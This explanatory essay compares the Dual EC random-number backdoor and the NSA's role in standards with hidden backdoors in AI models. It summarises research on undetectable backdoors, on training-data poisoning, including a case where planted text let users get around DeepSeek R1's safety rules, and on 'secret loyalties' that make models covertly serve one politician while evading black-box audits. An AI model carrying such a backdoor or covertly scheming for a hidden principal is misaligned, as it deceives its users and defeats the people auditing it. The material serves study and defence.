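People who distrust the NSA's role in cryptography could make a similar argument about AI. An agency that both breaks and protects systems has a motive to weaken standards, and a civilian standards body that depends on the agency's expertise may not notice if it does. The United States has a similar arrangement for AI, in which NIST writes guidance, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, and the NSA also examines models before release. These critics could conclude that the NSA should have no part in AI standards, or that international bodies should write them.

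Very few people seem to have argued this about AI standards. The clearest version may be a comment on an online forum. The commenter imagined that the NSA was doing something dangerous with AI and that NIST rigged its safety criteria to allow it. The commenter suggested that international groups should write such criteria instead. Published commentary mostly uses Dual EC in debates about encryption.

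The claim about motive has the best support, because the Snowden documents describe a programme to weaken commercial encryption. But the NSA doesn't always gain from weak standards. It approved AES for classified data, and Kostyuk and Landau argue that trusted NIST standards now serve American security. In AI, the agency might want to know about flaws in models that other people rely on, or prefer a test that overlooks a capability it uses, but there is no public evidence of either.

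CAISI also looks less dependent than NIST was in 2005. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), CAISI had completed 14 voluntary tests of unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by January 2026. It had also reported security flaws to three leading American developers, which fixed them. In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency able to test top models by attacking them. CAISI's record suggests that this is overstated, though the claim may well be true of code-breaking. CAISI does work with at least six other agencies, including by sharing expertise, testing resources and privileged access to models.

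CAISI's tests and guidelines also differ legally, because they are voluntary and have no counterpart to the FIPS clause that pushed companies towards using the NSA's points. But foreign governments have reason to be cautious even without suspecting a hidden motive. CAISI's official mandate includes ensuring the "dominance of U.S. AI standards", and the center has written an annex on Chinese models for the intelligence agencies.

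### Where influence could hide

Dual EC gave an advantage only to whoever knew d. AI standards are mostly test methods and advice, and nothing in them gives an advantage only to someone who holds a secret. CAISI's guidelines on the misuse of AI models, for example, went through a public draft, comments from more than 70 experts, and a second draft. If the NSA had persuaded NIST to include a weak recommendation, anyone could have read it and objected, and the weakness would have helped every attacker equally.

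Hidden influence would have to be in the parts that nobody publishes. Evaluators often keep test questions secret with good reason, since developers could train models on them and some contain dangerous information. But that secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing what the test leaves out. Similarly, if a threshold is classified, a developer might learn that a model passed without anyone outside government knowing how much danger counted as acceptable.

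Undisclosed reviews are even harder to check. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article names no source and identifies none of the models. If the report is accurate, the government is making decisions about models without publishing its rules or the results. Shumow and Ferguson could find the attack on Dual EC because NIST had published the algorithm. Outside researchers can test a released model, but those tests won't show why the government held another one back.

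The NSA's two missions conflict most directly in security testing. An agency that finds a flaw in a model can report it to the developer or keep it for its own use. CAISI reported the flaws it found. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose ordinary software flaws or keep them secret, and Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy. Agencies could face the same choice with AI models, even if every published standard were sound.

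### Would an international body be safer?

ISO, an international body, approved Dual EC in 2005 after the United States objected to a draft that omitted it. In 2018 it rejected two other NSA designs, the ciphers Simon and Speck, for one standard. By then its experts were suspicious and willing to insist on an explanation.

Even so, the objectors to Simon and Speck only narrowly succeeded. The second ballot reached the two-thirds threshold, and the project could have gone ahead if the objectors had given up. Many national bodies have no experts who can judge a cipher, so they abstain or approve by default. The later RFID standards show that a proposal can fail in one committee and succeed in another.

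An international forum can also depend on one country's expertise. CAISI launched an international network on AI measurement, which NIST describes as a place where "U.S. best practices are adopted by international partners". Foreign members would need their own evaluators, access to the models and a practical way to refuse those practices. The AES competition may be a better model than ISO. A national agency ran it, but outsiders supplied the designs and attacked them in public.

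### December 2026

The NSA's role became a current issue in early December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms. VandeHei reports that these companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in this area, and that the government asked them to pause.

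On 7 December, The Jerusalem Post ran a Reuters story, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, which reported that the NSA was considering further steps. The agency might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and ask for a first look at significant findings. Two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to its questions.

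The case for involving the NSA is serious. It has more experience of code-breaking than any AI company, and intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. Publishing an attack before people have replaced the affected algorithms could also do great harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". His view carries some weight because the rules would bind his own company, but it supports the government's authority, not each of the reported proposals.

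*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed. Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, cites Dual EC and the Clipper chip, a 1993 plan to give the government access to encrypted messages. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in Clipper, and the government eventually dropped the plan. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Researchers abroad can look for the same weaknesses, so it is uncertain how much time a pause by three American companies gains.

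Dual EC is only indirectly relevant to these proposals, because controlling research is different from writing standards. On standards, the NSA was pushing in the safer direction in December, when it urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to post-quantum algorithms faster. Soghoian notes that the NSA was also the most useful source of technical information while NIST said very little. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret, a question nobody without access to classified information can answer.

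The history of Dual EC is more relevant to the proposed first look. Academic and industry researchers found the bias and publicised the backdoor without needing anyone's permission. The NSA saw the attack early, in Certicom's patent application, but NIST still published the standard with the same P and Q. Early access for the NSA would protect the public only if the agency had to warn whoever maintains the affected standard by a fixed date. Reuters reported no such duty among the proposals.

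## Is Dual EC a precedent for AI models with hidden backdoors?

In 1996, ten years before NIST published Dual EC, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung introduced the type of backdoor it appears to contain. The designer builds a public key into a system so that only the holder of the matching private key can exploit it. Young and Yung named the study of such attacks kleptography in 1997. An ordinary backdoor, such as a password left in the code, works for anyone who finds it. An engineer who takes apart a kleptographic system may find the public key and understand its purpose, but still can't use the backdoor without the private key.

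In Dual EC, Q acts as the public key. Its private key is the number e for which Q = eP. The secret number d is the inverse of e, meaning that d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the number of points on the curve, so anyone who has one of them can quickly compute the other. In the earlier 19-point example, d is 7 and e is 11, and 7 × 11 = 77 = 4 × 19 + 1.

The owner of a backdoor might want to hide three things: that a backdoor is possible, that someone holds its key, and that the holder is using it. Dual EC hid only the last two, since anyone could work out from the published standard that a backdoor was possible. A designer who multiplies the point P by a secret random number gets a point Q with exactly the same probability distribution as one that an honest designer picks at random, so no examination of Q can show whether anyone kept the key, however powerful the computer. Using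 the key also leaves no trace, because the attacker only eavesdrops and calculates.

### Undetectable backdoors in theory

Several papers on machine learning cite Dual EC. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026), a paper on watermarks for AI-written text, calls it "the canonical example of a backdoored generator deployed at scale". The theory of undetectable backdoors in AI began with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), which cites both Dual EC and Young and Yung. In its main example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a key that shows how to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

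Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that produces a model and a backdoor key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than chance at guessing which procedure produced a given model. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only send the model inputs and see its answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even when they can also read the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

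The black-box result covers every kind of classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography needs the same assumption. The construction relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An inspector who reads the weights may notice the signature check but still can't find any input that triggers it. Someone reading the Dual EC standard is in a very similar position.

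The white-box result is much narrower, covering two kinds of small network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. For one kind, the result assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as post-quantum cryptography does. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables. In both cases, the dishonest trainer runs the client's chosen algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers.

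These white-box backdoors are easy to copy, since anyone who learns how the attacker altered one input can alter others in the same way. The lattice version has a worse problem. As Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, outsiders can efficiently find altered inputs that fool the model more effectively than those made with the key. The backdoor is well hidden, but it doesn't give its owner the special power that a kleptographic design is meant to provide.

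Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction is the closest counterpart to Dual EC in machine learning. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is random, compresses the input and stays fixed during training. Every such network has pairs of different inputs that produce almost identical outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. However, a dishonest trainer who generates the first layer in a special way can make such a partner for any input. Like d, these hidden relationships exist whether or not anyone knows them.

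With suitable settings, the altered network is statistically so close to an unaltered one that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which is which. In small tests with 100 input values, using the planted secret brought outputs roughly 190 to 390 million times closer together than the best of three search methods could. The proof of statistical undetectability does not cover a backdoor that strong, although Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient tests would probably still miss it. They also suggest a harmless use, in which a company reveals the secret to prove that it trained the model.

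None of this carries over easily to large language models, because their developers train the first layer along with the rest. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to these models by scrambling a program so that nobody can learn how it works. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls this technique still impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that it requires even the models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues designed a different backdoor for language models. Nobody can efficiently find its trigger, even with the weights, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), it falls short of full white-box undetectability.

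### Certifying a model and neutralising a backdoor

The 2022 results are bad news for anyone who wants to certify that a finished model is robust, meaning that no tiny change to an input will fool it. Even if a training method always produces robust models, an undetectable backdoor for that method would let a dishonest trainer produce a model that no efficient test can tell from a robust one, although every input has a nearby version that fools it. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this would apply to any robust training method people might invent. The argument is valid, but it assumes that an undetectable backdoor exists for each such method. When inspectors can read the weights, the 2022 results establish this only for the two kinds of small network.

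A client could instead check the training. The trainer would have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, and the client would supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with others. This resembles the remedy for Dual EC, in which the designer derives Q by a procedure that anyone can repeat. Checking the training is expensive, and it works only when the client already knows how to train the model and is paying only for computing power.

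Goldwasser and colleagues also offer a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The client adds random noise to each input, runs the model on several noisy copies and averages the answers. If the attacker's changes are much smaller than the noise, they have little effect on the average. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The guarantee of accuracy also assumes that the right answer varies smoothly with the input. That is plausible for many measurements but doubtful for text, where one word can reverse the meaning.

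The noise also has to be random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes an attack on a closely related method, which uses noise to calculate how far an input can change before a model's answer might change. Altering one bit in every 64 from a common random number generator made this safe distance look up to 81 times larger than it was, and NIST's randomness tests did not catch the alteration. The paper cites Dual EC to show that this kind of access is realistic, but exaggerates Dual EC's reach by calling it the default for all encryption between 2006 and 2013. The paper's own backdoor has no secret key, and anyone who read the altered code could understand it, so it isn't kleptographic.

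Further training is a less reliable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change it, although a client who tried to train it would presumably notice. In 2025 Goldwasser and others proposed an "oblivious defense", which also removes backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls it the natural response when a defender can't obtain representative examples of the trigger.

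### Experiments on language models

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a study by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The report also describes a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and the text then let users get around the model's safety rules.

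In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a secret loyalty, which is more flexible than a fixed trigger and makes a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views. The training data also included examples of the model refusing in similar conversations about other politicians or with users who showed no extreme views.

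The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, at most 2.5% of those with the wrong kind of user, and at most 1% of those about another politician. Auditors then tried five ways of questioning the models. None exposed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, even when they knew what kind of user would activate it. Once they knew the politician, their best method worked 17% of the time. When an automated auditing tool was given both the politician and the kind of user, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of audits. But the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits even before the special training, so these figures are poor evidence that the tool detected the loyalty.

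Inspecting the training data worked better. A second AI model, asked to rate samples for suspicious content, could pick out poisoned conversations even when they were a small share of the data, although it made more mistakes as that share fell. But Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

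Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box audits, so their results do not show whether someone with the weights could find the loyalty. In another test, described by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, auditors with a model's weights and training data found a hidden goal that researchers had planted, while a team that could only question the model did not. Lamerton and Roger also cite researchers who detected backdoored models with simple measurements of their internal activity, though it is uncertain whether this would work on models trained to resist it.

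None of these experiments reaches the theoretical standard of undetectability, which requires every efficient test to fail. They show only that certain audits failed. Kaneko gives a reason to think that the most common method of attack can't even keep a trigger rule as secret as d. If an attacker plants the rule only by labelling training examples as triggers or not, the model has to learn it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, training won't put it into the attacker's model either.

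Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. After 10,000 trigger examples, the models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same amount of data reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, which made finding the rule a small problem related to the lattice problems used in cryptography. Both the models and the defender stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned the rule.

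This is encouraging for defenders, but it assumes they already have representative examples of the trigger, which are often the hardest thing to get. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing search tool. When the trigger was a single phrase or two phrases appearing together, the tool's examples worked as well as perfect ones. The defence sometimes failed with nine phrases and mostly failed with ten. The theorem also does not rule out an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions.

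### Secret loyalties and the intelligence agencies

Banerjee and Aarne think the most serious long-term danger is a more advanced kind of secret loyalty, in which a model needs no trigger and schemes for its principal whenever it has the chance. They judge that current models can't do this but may soon be able to. They consider foreign governments the most likely attackers, and also warn about company executives, who can often override security controls.

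Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to help defend AI models against hidden backdoors. Intelligence agencies would test AI companies' security by trying to break into their training data, computing clusters and development systems. NIST would write voluntary security standards, building up to protection against operations with 1,000 people and budgets near $1 billion. (In 2025 NIST published a classification of attacks on AI, including data poisoning, to inform later standards.) The NSA would join the FBI and other agencies in a centre where they and AI developers would exchange information about threats. As a precedent, Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team exposed serious weaknesses in American military networks and infrastructure.

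The main text of Banerjee and Aarne's report does not mention Dual EC, which is a precedent for a different kind of NSA involvement. An agency that practises breaking into a developer's training systems learns how to reach the place where someone would plant a backdoor. There is no evidence that any agency wants to plant one, and the plan sensibly has private companies, not intelligence teams, attack the models themselves, using separate test systems. But the report also recommends classifying the results, which would make it hard for outsiders to check what the agencies had found and whether the developers had fixed it.

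They also propose that developers sign each approved version of a model and regularly check that the version in use matches it. A similar check would have exposed the intruders' replacement of Q at Juniper, as long as they could not also alter the reference copy. It would not have detected a problem with the Q in NIST's standard, because that was the approved version.

### Comparing the two cases

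| | Dual EC | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can insert the backdoor? | Whoever chooses P and Q | The developer, an insider, or an outsider who gets text into the training data |
| What can an inspector see? | The complete design, including the fact that d exists | Often only the model's answers; at best, billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret |
| Can someone steal the key? | Only by obtaining or computing d | Yes, if it is a trigger phrase, which works for anyone who sees it |
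| Can someone replace it? | Yes, by changing Q | Yes, by retraining the model or swapping its weights |
| How can users repair it? | Switch to another generator, though recorded traffic stays readable | Retrain or replace the model, though any code it has written stays suspect |
| Who shares the flaw? | Everyone who uses the same Q | Everyone who uses the model or builds on it |

The precedent is strongest where a supplier provides random-looking numbers whose origin customers cannot check. It applies almost exactly to the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, and the remedy in both cases is to generate the numbers by a public procedure. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warned that one compromised model could pass its backdoor to the many others that developers build from it, much as RSA's customers received Dual EC by default. But no standard requires everyone to use the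 same weights, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work.

The comparison is weaker for the language models that people use. Their known backdoors are mostly trigger phrases or learned habits, without a private key that stays secret while the backdoor is in use. These backdoors are also harder to rule out, because nobody can read a language model's weights the way Shumow and Ferguson read the Dual EC specification. NIST could withdraw Dual EC without proving that anyone held the private key d, because the same standard contained three other generators. Governments have no such alternative for language models, since any model now available might contain a backdoor.

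Defenders of AI models do, though, have one advantage over users of Dual EC. The holder of d could read traffic while the generator behaved as its users expected, so monitoring it would have revealed nothing. A backdoored model has to do something for the backdoor's owner, such as writing insecure code or giving slanted advice, and the owner usually has to get a trigger into its input first. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend monitoring models in use and restricting what they can do, even if they have passed every test. These measures can limit the damage from an undiscovered backdoor, but they depend on someone recognising the harmful output, and an occasional security bug in a large program may look like an ordinary mistake.
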